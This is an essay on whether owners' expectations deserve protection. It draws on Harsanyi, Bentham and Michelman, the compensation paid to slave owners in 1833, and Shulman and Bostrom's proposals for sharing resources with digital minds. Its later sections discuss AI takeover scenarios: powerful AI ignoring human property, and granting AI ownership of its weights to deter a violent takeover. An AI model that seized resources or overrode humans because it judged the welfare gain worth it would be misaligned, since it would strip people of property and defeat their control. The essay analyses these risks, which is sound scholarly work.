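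Harsanyi can avoid the circularity by comparing each rule together with the expectations it would produce. In the example of the land worth 1.5 to the newcomer, a well-known rule that protects the owner produces 100 units, and a well-known rule that transfers the land produces 150. Nobody is disappointed when the government does what everyone has always expected, so D is zero in both cases and can't justify permanent protection. The remaining argument for protection is that, under the transfer rule, owners may worry for years about when the newcomers will come, and may save less.

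Owners can reply that they never worked out the best rule and that nobody could reasonably have asked them to. Someone who bought a farm in 1950 could predict from the law and from how governments usually behaved that she would keep it, without relying on any view about which rule was best. If the government takes the farm, the loss will upset her plans just as much even if a perfect reasoner could have foreseen it.

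This seems right, and it means that D is a real loss when a society changes from one rule to another. But the argument does not apply to anyone who buys land after the government has credibly announced the change, so it supports advance warning or compensation rather than permanent protection.

The risk people knew they were taking also matters. The saver who invested when the newcomer had a 10 percent chance of arriving could expect 135 units in return for 100. If he arrives, she has lost a gamble that was worth taking, so she has less reason to complain than someone who had never heard of such newcomers.

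Owners might also try to strengthen their claims. Kydland and Prescott describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. People build there anyway, because they know the government will put up dams to protect the houses once they exist. Similarly, if property were protected whenever losing it would cause great disappointment, an owner who heard that newcomers were coming could build an expensive house on her land so that losing it would disappoint her more. A rule can prevent this by counting only the plans people made before the transfer was announced.

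A levy for newcomers would still be hard to present as a one-off. Unlike a war, the arrival of newcomers may not end, and each group could ask for a levy on whoever owned property at the time. The government may also control how many arrive, for instance through immigration policy, and the levy would then fail Eichengreen's third condition. Owners would have little reason to believe a levy was the last unless they expected the government to limit later arrivals.

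## Paying slave owners in 1833: compensation for lost expectations

A government that can't convincingly promise never to take property again can instead pay for what it takes. Britain paid slave owners on a huge scale when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Nobody should have been able to own human beings, so the case tests whether owners' expectations deserve any weight when the ownership itself was unjust.

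### What the owners and the enslaved received

In the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament called it "just and expedient" to free the slaves and to give "a reasonable Compensation" to those who would lose the right to their services. The freed people received nothing, while the owners received £20 million, which was 40 percent of government spending that year according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024).

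*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that the Act emancipated more than 800,000 people. The £20 million in compensation therefore came to roughly £25 per person freed, though the rate differed between colonies. It was about £21 in Barbados, for example, and about £32 at the Cape of Good Hope. The government borrowed £15 million of the money and issued the other £5 million as government stock. Researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to a submission to the REF, a national assessment of university research. India was an exception to the Act, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*.

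On 1 August 1834, only enslaved children under six became fully free. Everyone else became an "apprenticed labourer" and had to keep working for the same owner. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week until August 1840 at the latest, and the others had to serve until August 1838. Owners had to feed, clothe and house their apprentices and could not separate them from their families, but they could still sell the right to an apprentice's labour or leave it in a will. King's Collections, an online exhibition site, explains that apprentices worked without pay for three quarters of the working week. They earned wages for the other quarter and could use their savings to buy their freedom early.

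Apprenticeship in effect compensated the owners a second time, through the unpaid work of the freed people. Over six years, 45 hours a week comes to about 14,000 hours. In the *Introduction* to a history of these payments, Beauvois notes that compensation was supposed to be for victims, but governments treated the owners as the injured party. Many other countries that abolished slavery in the Americas also paid the owners.

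Apprenticeship was also an announced phase-out, but it ended for everyone in the British West Indies on 1 August 1838, two years before the final date Parliament had set for field workers. Any owner who had planned on those two years of labour was disappointed. A published timetable can therefore give owners less security than it seems to, because a later government may shorten it.

### Bentham's slower plan

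In the third part of *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham has no doubt that slaves would gain more from freedom than their masters would lose. If each master had only one slave, he says, the good and evil of slavery might be nearly equal. But masters own slaves by the hundred or the thousand, so many people suffer for the advantage of one.

He adds that free workers produce more. A slave who shows how much he can do will have to do that much every day, and if he saves anything, his master or his master's agents may take it. Most slaves therefore have no reason to think about the future. This is the argument for secure property, but here it counts against the owners, because the law that protected their expectations prevented many more people from forming expectations of their own.

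Bentham nevertheless opposed sudden emancipation, which he feared could ruin the owners and lead to violence. He wanted slaves to be able to buy their freedom at a price they agreed with their masters. He rejected a price fixed by law because a master who didn't want to sell would keep his slaves too poor to pay it. If master and slave bargain, the master has a reason to let the slave prosper so that he can pay more. But the master can also refuse to sell, or demand everything the slave has saved. Under the 1833 Act, an apprentice could buy his discharge at an appraised price even if his employer objected.

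Bentham would also free slaves whose owner died without a direct heir. More distant relatives who knew the law would not hope to inherit the slaves, so there would be "no injustice, when no expectation was disappointed". When an estate passed to a close relative, a tenth of the slaves would go free, chosen by lot to prevent favouritism. He wanted to free whole families together, so that a father would not remain a slave while his son was free.

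Freeing a tenth of the remaining slaves at each inheritance would leave 90 percent in slavery after the first inheritance and 81 percent after the second, ignoring births and other routes to freedom. It would take seven inheritances to free more than half, or 175 years if an estate passed to a new heir every 25 years.

Bentham spares the living owner by making others wait, as he does in his general plan for inheritance. Here they wait for their liberty, and it is hard to accept that this is not unjust just because no heir is disappointed. The danger of violence could justify some delay, but only as much as is needed to avoid it. Bentham himself reports that some Polish landowners freed all their serfs at once, and that their land became more valuable every year.

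He was less patient with slave traders who wanted compensation for losing their trade. In a 1789 letter quoted on the website Butterflies and Wheels, he compares them to receivers of stolen goods and asks, "Were there no innocent callings to resort to?" One could ask the same question of anyone who bought a plantation.

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill distinguishes a past wrong from an unjust institution. He would usually leave land stolen generations ago with its present holder, for much the same reason as in the earlier case of the seized farm. But the passage of time does not protect an unjust institution such as slavery, because the owner wrongs the slave again every day. Mill calls an unjust institution "a perpetual repetition of bad acts".

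Mill thought the slave owners should be paid, even though they had no claim to keep their slaves. In a passage that Liberty Fund (2015) quotes, he lists slave emancipation among the reforms that "require compensation to individual interests".

### When should a government pay?

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, sets out how a utilitarian government would decide whether to compensate people who lose from a new measure. It would compare three amounts of money:

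- *Efficiency gains* (E) are what the gainers would pay to have the measure, minus what the losers would demand for accepting it.
- *Demoralization costs* (M) are the harm done by offering no compensation. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the production lost when they, or others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.
- *Settlement costs* (S) are the time, effort and resources needed to settle the claims. They do not include the compensation itself.

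If the government goes ahead, it must bear either M or S, so it should choose the smaller. If even the smaller is greater than E, it should drop the measure. Here is how this might work for a new road, with figures in millions of dollars.

| What the road does | E | M | S | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys ten houses | 200 | 80 | 30 | Build it and pay the owners |
| Takes a few customers from each of 5,000 shops | 200 | 80 | 120 | Build it without paying |
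| Cuts a city in two | 200 | 300 | 250 | Don't build it |

M differs from D, the disappointment cost. M arises only if the government doesn't pay, and much of it may fall on people who have lost nothing. Compensation could reduce M to zero and still leave some of D. For example, a weaver who receives the full price of his house may still miss it because he built it himself.

Michelman says utilitarians value security "only as a shield for morale". On this view, an owner has little claim to compensation, however large her loss, if refusing to pay would discourage hardly anyone. Michelman himself thinks the right test is whether it would be fair not to pay.

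In 1833 the slave owners argued, in effect, that M would be enormous. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, reports that their lobbyists warned that abolition without compensation would weaken the protection of all property. They probably exaggerated. If a rule denies owners compensation only when the government frees human beings, someone who owns a cotton mill or a field can see that it doesn't apply to her. The lobbyists also had an interest in predicting alarm. Michelman points out that governments can't measure demoralization by asking the people who want compensation, because they have a reason not to answer truthfully.

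His measure of efficiency gains is even harder to apply to slavery. People who own nothing can't pay much for their freedom, however badly they want it, so their gain from abolition would look tiny. Yet if they were already free, no ordinary sum would persuade them to become slaves. Harsanyi's method avoids this problem because it measures how much better people's lives would go, not how much they can pay. Newcomers who arrive without money would also do badly under a test based on what people will pay.

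There was a simpler reason to compensate the owners. Anson and Bennett describe the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. If the owners could otherwise have delayed abolition for years, the £20 million may have been worth paying. But this reason depends on their political power and gives their expectations no moral weight, just as a good reason to pay a ransom doesn't give the kidnapper a right to it.

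### Too much security

Harsanyi stresses the useful things people do when they feel secure, but security can also lead people to invest in things that society will have good reason to stop. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like any other. When customers lose interest in a product, nobody compensates the manufacturer, who therefore has a reason to think ahead. Kaplow thinks markets generally handle the risk of legal change better than government relief does. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, explains Kaplow's two main points: compensation weakens people's incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law, and people can insure themselves against the risk if insurance markets work well.

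Suppose a company can build a chemical plant for $60 million. The plant will earn $100 million if it stays open, but there is a 50 percent chance that scientists will find that it poisons a river, in which case the government will close it before it earns anything. Without compensation, the company would earn $50 million on average, which is less than the plant costs, so it doesn't build. If the government promises to make up any lost earnings, the company is sure of its $100 million and builds. The promise makes the company secure, but it also leads the company to build a plant that should not exist.

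Similarly, if planters expected no compensation, they would pay less for slaves as abolition became more likely, and some would invest elsewhere. If they expected full compensation, the prospect of abolition would give them no reason to do either. Kaplow's argument therefore supports Bentham's reply to the slave traders.

The argument works only if the legal change is desirable. If governments often took property to reward their friends, people would rightly fear change, and that fear would discourage good investments along with bad ones. The argument also requires that people can foresee the change. Insurance may fail when every owner loses at the same time, since an insurer who had covered all the planters would have faced £20 million in claims.

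Owners also have a better claim if the government encouraged them to invest. *Tax transitions opportunistic retroactivity* argues that when Congress uses a tax subsidy to encourage useful investment, people who invested before the law changed should keep the subsidy. Otherwise investors would have less reason to respond to the next subsidy, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

Slave owners also accused successive British governments of condoning and encouraging slavery, according to the historian Kathleen Mary Butler, quoted in Mises Wire. Such encouragement might give owners a complaint against the government, and perhaps give taxpayers a reason to share the loss. It can't justify apprenticeship, because the enslaved people had no part in encouraging slavery.

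### Exempting those who acted under the old law

Instead of paying owners, a government can exempt them from the new rule. Lawyers call this *grandfathering*. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a firm that installed a smoke scrubber in its factory five years ago, as the law required. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should obviously use it, but the existing one perhaps should not.

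Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of harm with no scrubber, $40,000 with the old scrubber and $20,000 with the new one, which costs $30,000. The new scrubber prevents $80,000 of harm at a new factory, but only another $20,000 at an existing factory that has the old one, which is less than it costs. The law should therefore require the new scrubber only in new factories. If it can't treat the two differently, it should stay as it is until the benefits at new factories outweigh the waste at old ones.

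Shavell limits this argument to precautions that last. A firm can change how often it inspects its tanks for leaks at any time, so its past inspections don't justify an exemption. Firms also don't need an exemption if they simply have to pay for the harm they cause. The existing factory would then keep its old scrubber anyway, because replacing it would cost $30,000 and save only $20,000 in damages. Shavell thinks Kaplow's case against relief holds for rules that make firms pay for harm, and for many taxes, but not where the law sets a standard that firms must meet.

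In the example, the reason to exempt the firm is that its old scrubber still prevents most of the harm, not that the firm once spent money on it. Slave owners had also spent money under the old law, but nothing they had bought made slavery less harmful. Exempting them would have left the whole harm in place, so Shavell's argument doesn't support them.

The argument gives some support to an owner who has adapted her land to her own needs. If a newcomer would have to knock down a good house and build something else, that cost counts against the transfer. But this supports protecting the house only while it lasts, and it doesn't support protecting the land. Shavell criticises the American rules that exempt old power plants from newer pollution standards, because their owners can keep repairing and altering the plants and so stay exempt for a very long time. A landowner with a similar exemption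 could keep renewing her house to hold on to the land.

### Can Harsanyi ignore the slave owners' expectations?

Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprint, he explains that our moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

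Some slave owners must have enjoyed their power over other people, and Harsanyi could ignore that enjoyment. But a widow in Bath might have inherited a share of a Jamaican plantation she had never seen. She wishes nobody harm, wants only the income, and would be just as happy if it came from a coal mine. Her wish to keep it isn't sadistic, envious, resentful or malicious, so Harsanyi's list doesn't exclude it. An ordinary landowner's hope of keeping her farm when newcomers arrive is even harder to call malicious.

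Harsanyi's requirement that preferences be informed may not exclude the widow's wish either. Some people in her position would give up the income if they fully understood how the slaves lived, but others would still want the money after learning all the facts and reasoning carefully.

Harsanyi saw that his list might be too narrow. In a note, he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests. Malice would then be one example of an illegitimate interest. But Nelson gave no clear test for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and Harsanyi didn't have one either. He wrote that a satisfactory theory would be "a major step forward" and left the question for another occasion. Michelman also restricts his concern to "justified" expectations.

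One possible test is whether the rule that created the expectation was good when the person came to rely on it. Slavery fails this test because it was never the best rule. A farmer who bought land before anyone had heard of super-beneficiaries would usually pass, even if their arrival later made another rule better. The test sensibly rewards people for relying on good laws and gives them a reason to be wary of bad ones. But it is demanding for buyers, who may not know which laws are good, and it would protect fewer of them as the arrival of super-beneficiaries became more likely.

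Even this test is better suited to deciding whom to compensate than to deciding whose suffering counts. The widow will be miserable if she loses her income, and a utilitarian has no obvious reason to ignore that misery. It can count in full without justifying slavery. About 17 people were freed for every owner known to have received an award, so to justify slavery, an owner's loss would on average have had to exceed the combined gain of 17 people from their freedom.

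It also doesn't follow that the owners should have received the money. £100 would probably have done far more good for a freed family with no land or savings than for the widow. A utilitarian could justify paying her instead only if it brought some further benefit, such as preventing widespread alarm about property or getting abolition through Parliament sooner.

### Freedom is different from a greater capacity for welfare

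The enslaved people wanted control over their own bodies and lives, not a newcomer's share of someone else's property. Their claim would have been just as strong if they had got less welfare from each acre or pound than their owners did.

Bentham's argument is uncomfortable because it depends on adding up gains and losses. If one master gained enormously more from slavery than an ordinary person could, the total might favour slavery even with a thousand slaves. Most people would still think slavery was wrong and would doubt the calculation. Harsanyi could answer that the best moral code would firmly protect everyone's freedom, since few things matter more to people's security. But he allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any right, so his theory can't rule out slavery in every imaginable case.

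The injustice of slavery is also not a general reason to disregard landowners' expectations. A farmer who bought her land honestly doesn't wrong a newcomer by arriving first. If she should give up the land, it is because the newcomer would gain so much from it. She therefore has a much better claim to compensation than the slave owners had.

### Protecting a thing and protecting its value

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the usual legal terms for different kinds of protection. Under a *property rule*, nobody can take a thing unless its owner agrees to sell it. Under a *liability rule*, others can take it if they pay a price set by a court or official, so the owner is sure only of receiving its value. An *inalienability rule* forbids the owner to sell it.

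The 1833 Act gave slave owners something like the second kind of protection, since Parliament set the price and they couldn't refuse it. The Act then made slavery unlawful, so nobody could buy a person again. If the owners' expectations deserved any protection, only money could provide it, because letting them keep what they expected to keep would have meant continuing slavery.

With land, a government could give newcomers the property and compensate the owner for its value. But this may defeat the purpose if the newcomer gets more welfare from everything. Suppose the government takes land worth 100 units of utility to its owner and pays her enough to buy other things worth the same to her. If the newcomer could have got ten times as much utility from that money, the payment deprives him of 1,000 units, as much as he gains from the land. Michelman's formula omits this loss because it treats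 compensation as a transfer of money from one person to another.

Compensation works better if the newcomer can also produce more. If the owner grows 100 units of food on the land and the newcomer could grow 200, he can give her 100 and keep 100. She eats as well as before, and he gains 1,000 units of utility. Total utility is 1,100. It would be 2,000 if he kept all the food, so protecting the value of her land still lowers total utility by 900, and the resulting security would have to be worth at least that much.

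Protecting a particular thing can sometimes require a smaller sacrifice than protecting the value of the whole holding. Suppose the owner's house and garden take up only 4 of her 100 units of land, but losing them would cause 60 units of disappointment. If she keeps them, she is 64 units better off and the newcomer is 40 units worse off. She should therefore keep her home even though he could make better use of the land. The same reasoning wouldn't protect a house she rents out to strangers and thinks of only as a source of income.

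## Digital minds with a greater capacity for welfare: Shulman and Bostrom's proposals

The newcomer who gets ten times as much welfare as a human from each unit of land has so far been hypothetical. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Shulman and Bostrom say they think engineers could one day build such beings, and that the ratio may be higher than ten to one. They ask what would then happen to human property and propose a compromise.

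### Why digital minds might gain more

Computer hardware may become much cheaper to run than a human body. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also run fast enough to live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Engineers could free them from boredom and the other mechanisms that make human pleasures fade, and anyone with enough hardware could copy them.

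Speed also explains how a newcomer could keep gaining from each further unit. A digital mind that buys more hardware can run faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its subjective life to increase nearly in proportion to the cost until speeds approach the limits of the technology.

Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that copying does not belong on this list. A million minds have more total welfare than one, but they do not necessarily get more welfare from each unit of resources. Mathers is correct, but copying still matters to owners because it can produce many poor newcomers very quickly.

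The case is less clear for preferences, which Harsanyi uses to measure welfare. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, a digital mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist. It already has what it wants and would gain nothing from anybody's land. A mind with superhumanly strong preferences would have a better claim, but their strength is hard to measure. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 1,000 would not change any of their choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whose preferences are stronger. Mathers also doubts that one conscious mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's. Even if Mathers is right, digital minds could have an advantage because they are cheap and fast.

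*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, conducted in early 2025. Respondents estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent, the mean was 23.1 percent and the most common answer was zero. Sceptics said that companies would have little reason to build such minds and would prefer many cheaper ones. Some doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others replied that even a few such minds could account for nearly all the welfare.

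These answers weaken Shulman and Bostrom's case less than they seem to. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that runs on a hundredth of the resources is a super-beneficiary in their sense, but it would not count as one under the survey question. The median respondent also expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. If the respondents are roughly right, though, owners should expect many ordinary minds that each use few resources, more than a single mind with an enormous capacity for welfare. The number of minds may be a poor guide to their welfare, because *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences.

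### What a utilitarian would do with human property

Shulman and Bostrom think a simple utilitarian who assumes that everyone will comply would straightforwardly conclude that humans should transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish "if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

That condition matters for Harsanyi too, because his defence of ownership depends mainly on the useful things people do when they feel secure. If digital minds did 99 percent of the work and every human stopped working in despair, output would fall by only 1 percent. The main remaining reason to protect human owners would be their distress. If digital minds get 120 times as much welfare from each unit of resources, the owners' security would have to be worth 119 times as much to them as everything they own to justify protecting their property.

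Many people who reject utilitarianism would say that a landowner doesn't have to give her land away and that nobody may take it just because someone else would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom reply that human property would still be at risk from principles that most people accept, such as equal welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children.

### A basic income that runs out

If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could fund a universal basic income from taxes. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds were entitled to it too. They give no figures, but a simple example shows the difficulty.

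A country has 1 million humans and spends 100 million units a year on its basic income. A human needs 50 units a year to survive, and a digital mind needs 1. There are 1,000 digital minds at first, and their number doubles every month.

| Months | Digital minds | Equal payment, in units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 1 million | 49.4 |
| 14 | 16 million | 5.8 |
| 16 | 66 million | 1.5 |

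After ten months, the payment is no longer enough to keep a human alive, but copying continues because each new mind still receives more than it costs to run. Copying stops being profitable only when the payment falls to 1 unit, which would support a human for about a week.

The government could instead spend the money wherever it bought the most life. This would be even worse for humans, because a unit of money buys a year of life for a digital mind and a week for a human.

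Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra money because they have greater needs, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. A government could likewise pay each human 50 units and each digital mind 1. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but in the example it gives humans less than six extra months. The money runs out when there are 50 million digital minds, before the end of the sixteenth month.

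The government could also raise taxes. Suppose the 100 million units come from a 25 percent tax on income from land, all of which belongs to humans. To go on paying everyone 100 units, the government has to raise the tax to 50 percent when there are 1 million digital minds, and to 100 percent when there are 3 million, which happens in less than a year. The owners still have title to their land, but they receive only the same payment as everyone else. Taxing the digital minds' wages might not help much, because Shulman and Bostrom expect competition between copies to push wages down towards the cost of running them.

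Elections could have the same result. After ten months the digital minds outnumber the humans, and if each has a vote, they can rewrite the law of property. Someone could also win any election by making enough copies of a mind that supports their side. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that societies would have to regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

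It may not even be clear how many persons there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that future AI systems could be persons without any feelings, if they had a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would recognise the claims of such persons but not treat them exactly like humans, partly because AI persons and humans would differ in what makes someone the same individual over time. We could not decide how many votes a thousand identical copies should have without knowing whether they are one person or a thousand.

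### Which human expectations would be disappointed?

Bentham's slow methods spare people disappointment by giving them decades to adjust, but a landowner in this example has less than a year. If she is 60 and planned to live on her rents, it hardly helps her that each tax increase was lawful.

How much humans lose also depends on what they expected to have. Suppose everything they own today is worth 100 units, and digital minds make the economy 10,000 times as large, or 1 million units. If humans keep 0.01 percent of it, they still have 100 units. Someone who expected to keep her house and her present income gets what she expected, but anyone who expected humans to go on owning everything, however large the economy became, would count a loss of 99.99 percent.

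Harsanyi's argument supports the first expectation much more strongly. People take out mortgages and have children on the assumption that they will keep roughly what they have. Hardly anyone plans their life around becoming 10,000 times richer, and few would stop working today if they lost the chance.

Investors who pay for the growth are an exception, since they might not build the hardware if they could keep none of the gains. But as with a patent, this is a reason to let them earn enough to make the investment worthwhile, not to give them a permanent share of everything that follows.

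Protecting what people have now must also mean protecting what they can buy with it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might compete for energy, land and minerals. A pensioner whose income stays the same will be much poorer if digital minds bid up the price of heating.

Many humans own very little and expect to live on their wages, which Shulman and Bostrom think could fall below what a human needs to survive. Protecting existing property would do little for them. They would need a basic income or some other share of the new wealth.

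### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

Someone who wants the highest total welfare would prefer the second policy and find the compromise about 99.99 percent as good. An ordinary human would prefer the first policy, but might find the compromise more than 90 percent as good because digital minds would create enormous wealth. Both sides should therefore prefer the compromise to an even chance of getting everything, which would be only about half as good to either side as its preferred policy.

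Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain the figure of 90 percent. They presumably think that extra wealth does little for people who are already extremely rich, but the figure depends on how little. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth raises human welfare by the same amount, and the economy becomes 10 billion times as large as what humans own today. Humans would gain ten of these increases if they got everything and six if they got 0.01 percent, so the compromise would be only 60 percent as good as getting everything. If human welfare instead stopped rising once people were a thousand times richer than now, the compromise would be just as good. Mathers adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well.

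The figure of 99.99 percent can also be misleading. Suppose again that the economy has 1 million units, each worth 10 to a super-beneficiary and 1 to a human. Total utility is 10 million if the super-beneficiaries have everything. Leaving 100 units to humans lowers it by 900, the same loss as when a single owner kept 100 units from a single newcomer. Someone who cared only about the total would still take those 100 units from humans, even though 900 is tiny compared with 10 million.

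Shulman and Bostrom therefore need other grounds for the compromise. One is that utilitarians might be wrong. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that only total welfare matters and gives the other 1 percent to an ordinary human point of view. If that person weights each view's score by these probabilities, giving everything to super-beneficiaries scores 99 and the compromise scores about 99.9. This argument works only if a point on one scale is worth as much as a point on the other. A utilitarian could reply that far more is at stake on the utilitarian view. When they discuss whether to create super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead to giving all resources to them.

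Shulman and Bostrom's other grounds for the compromise are that people hold many different values, that a bargain may avoid a destructive conflict, and that no other arrangement may be politically possible. Harsanyi could count the harm from a conflict among the effects of a rule, but his main argument, from secure rights, supports letting a particular woman keep her house, whereas the compromise gives a share to humanity as a whole. A government could honour the compromise while taking her house and dividing the 0.01 percent equally among all humans. However, the compromise still makes sense if humans no longer do any useful work, which is the case where Harsanyi's argument is weakest.

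Bostrom and Shulman later considered the minimum that humans should get. They find it plausible that everyone should have "a fantastically good life". They see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, or 0.0008 percent in total for 8 billion people. They see a still weaker case for leaving present humanity a share such as 10 percent, with ownership widely spread. That share would be 1,000 times as large as in the original compromise, and would lower the total utilitarian's score from 99.99 to about 90.

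Group prioritarianism can justify a similar compromise without appealing to uncertainty or conflict. It counts the welfare of whole groups and gives less weight to further gains for a group that already has a lot. Suppose the value of a group's welfare is the square root of that welfare, and super-beneficiaries get 10,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. The best division then gives humans about 0.01 percent of the resources, the share Shulman and Bostrom proposed. With a logarithm instead of a square root, humans get half. The division therefore depends heavily on the formula, and group prioritarianism gives no obvious reason to prefer one formula to another.

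Group prioritarianism would help humans in the basic-income example, because a million new copies would still belong to a single group and could not reduce the human share just by being numerous. But it needs a way to decide what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the copies regain their advantage. The view also gives no special protection to humans who own property, since it considers how well humans do as a group.

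### Keeping the bargain afterwards

Humans and the designers of digital minds might agree on the compromise in advance, but once the super-beneficiaries exist, they could produce more welfare by taking the last 0.01 percent. Harsanyi's neighbour with the bad back was similarly tempted to break his promise, but he had made it himself, whereas most digital minds would come into existence after the bargain.

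Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They also imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build or inspect together and then trust to enforce their agreement.

Such an arrangement would have to be extraordinarily stable. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their historical rate, sped up to match digital society, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose upheavals have historically come once every 100 years, and digital society moves 1,000 times as fast as ours. Someone who lives for 80 years would then see 800 upheavals. If her property had a 99 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surviving them all.

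*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* illustrates the same difficulty with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. This AI would do very well with 99.99 percent of the universe's resources, and humans would do very well with the rest, but nobody knows how to make such a deal binding. Humans learned to co-operate with others of roughly equal power, and they have treated weaker animals badly when those animals had something humans wanted. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also accepts that powerful AI might ignore human property rights, which would make human redistribution policies irrelevant. Its proposals assume that AI will respect those rights.

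Some recent proposals would give AI systems a reason to remain peaceful. *Against Coercion* (2026) recommends that an AI own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, so the AI would have less to gain from a violent takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says there is a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Whether their property rights would also protect human owners may depend on what digital minds expect from their own successors.

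### Equal status and limits on copying

Even if humans could enforce the bargain, it might be unfair to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom test this by asking whether people would accept a similar arrangement among humans. They propose two principles of non-discrimination, which say that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

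Mathers points out that the first of these principles protects digital minds less than it seems to. Someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

The principles do not require identical treatment. A rule letting present owners keep their land could apply equally to a human immigrant and a digital mind, and would protect a digital mind who bought a field. But if humans own all the land when digital minds arrive, the rule will favour humans for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar privileges to justify oppression, and they ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

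Limits on copying digital minds are easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict its use, since otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. They might limit permits or require parents to deposit enough money for each child's needs. People who could copy themselves might also have to share their vote with their copies. A society that would accept these rules for humans could fairly apply them to digital minds.

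Requiring a deposit would solve the problem in the basic-income example. If savings earn 5 percent a year, 20 units would pay for a digital mind forever. Anyone who made a copy would have to deposit that much, and the copy would live on the interest without reducing anybody else's payment.

Harsanyi's preference for average utility gives another reason to limit copying. If ten humans have a utility of 100 each, adding 1,000 digital minds with a utility of 5 each lowers the average from 100 to about 6, even if no human loses anything.

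None of this limits what each mind can use. Even if a society allowed only 1,000 digital minds, each could still gain welfare by using all the land in the country to power faster hardware.

### Designing minds that want humans to keep their property

A society could also design digital minds to support human property rights. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be defensible as part of the compromise. They compare it with the protection people already give to others who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The case would be stronger if the digital minds approved of the arrangement.

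Under Harsanyi's theory, their approval would add to total utility as well as making the bargain easier to keep. Suppose a digital mind would gain 1,000 units from taking an owner's land, but its preference that she keep the land is worth 950. If she keeps it, total utility is her 100 plus the mind's 950, or 1,050. If the mind takes it, the total is 1,000. This result comes entirely from the mind's preferences, not from the owner's security.

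Many people would object to parents who engineered their children to have particular loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the case of digital minds. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may have no neutral default. They might also be able to add respect for human property without causing the inner conflict that a human child might suffer.

But the same method could make almost any treatment look acceptable. A company could design minds that wanted to work unpaid for its shareholders, and count their satisfaction as a benefit. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not enough to protect an AI if someone has engineered the consent, and that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited class. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the design of sentient digital minds, such as the ability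 to express their interests freely and to refuse tasks for good reasons. A mind that met these standards could still care about human owners but would also be free to say that their share was too large.

### Should anyone create them?

Humans could avoid these problems by not creating super-beneficiaries. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes the same argument about "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings super-patients, because their interests would count for more even if they got no more welfare from resources.

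Agar argues that post-persons are probably possible. A stone has no moral status, a sheep has some, and a person has more. There seems to be no limit to how far reasoning could improve beyond the human level, so there may well be a higher status than ours, even if we can't describe it. People already sacrifice monkeys in medical experiments for human benefit, and post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice humans in the same way.

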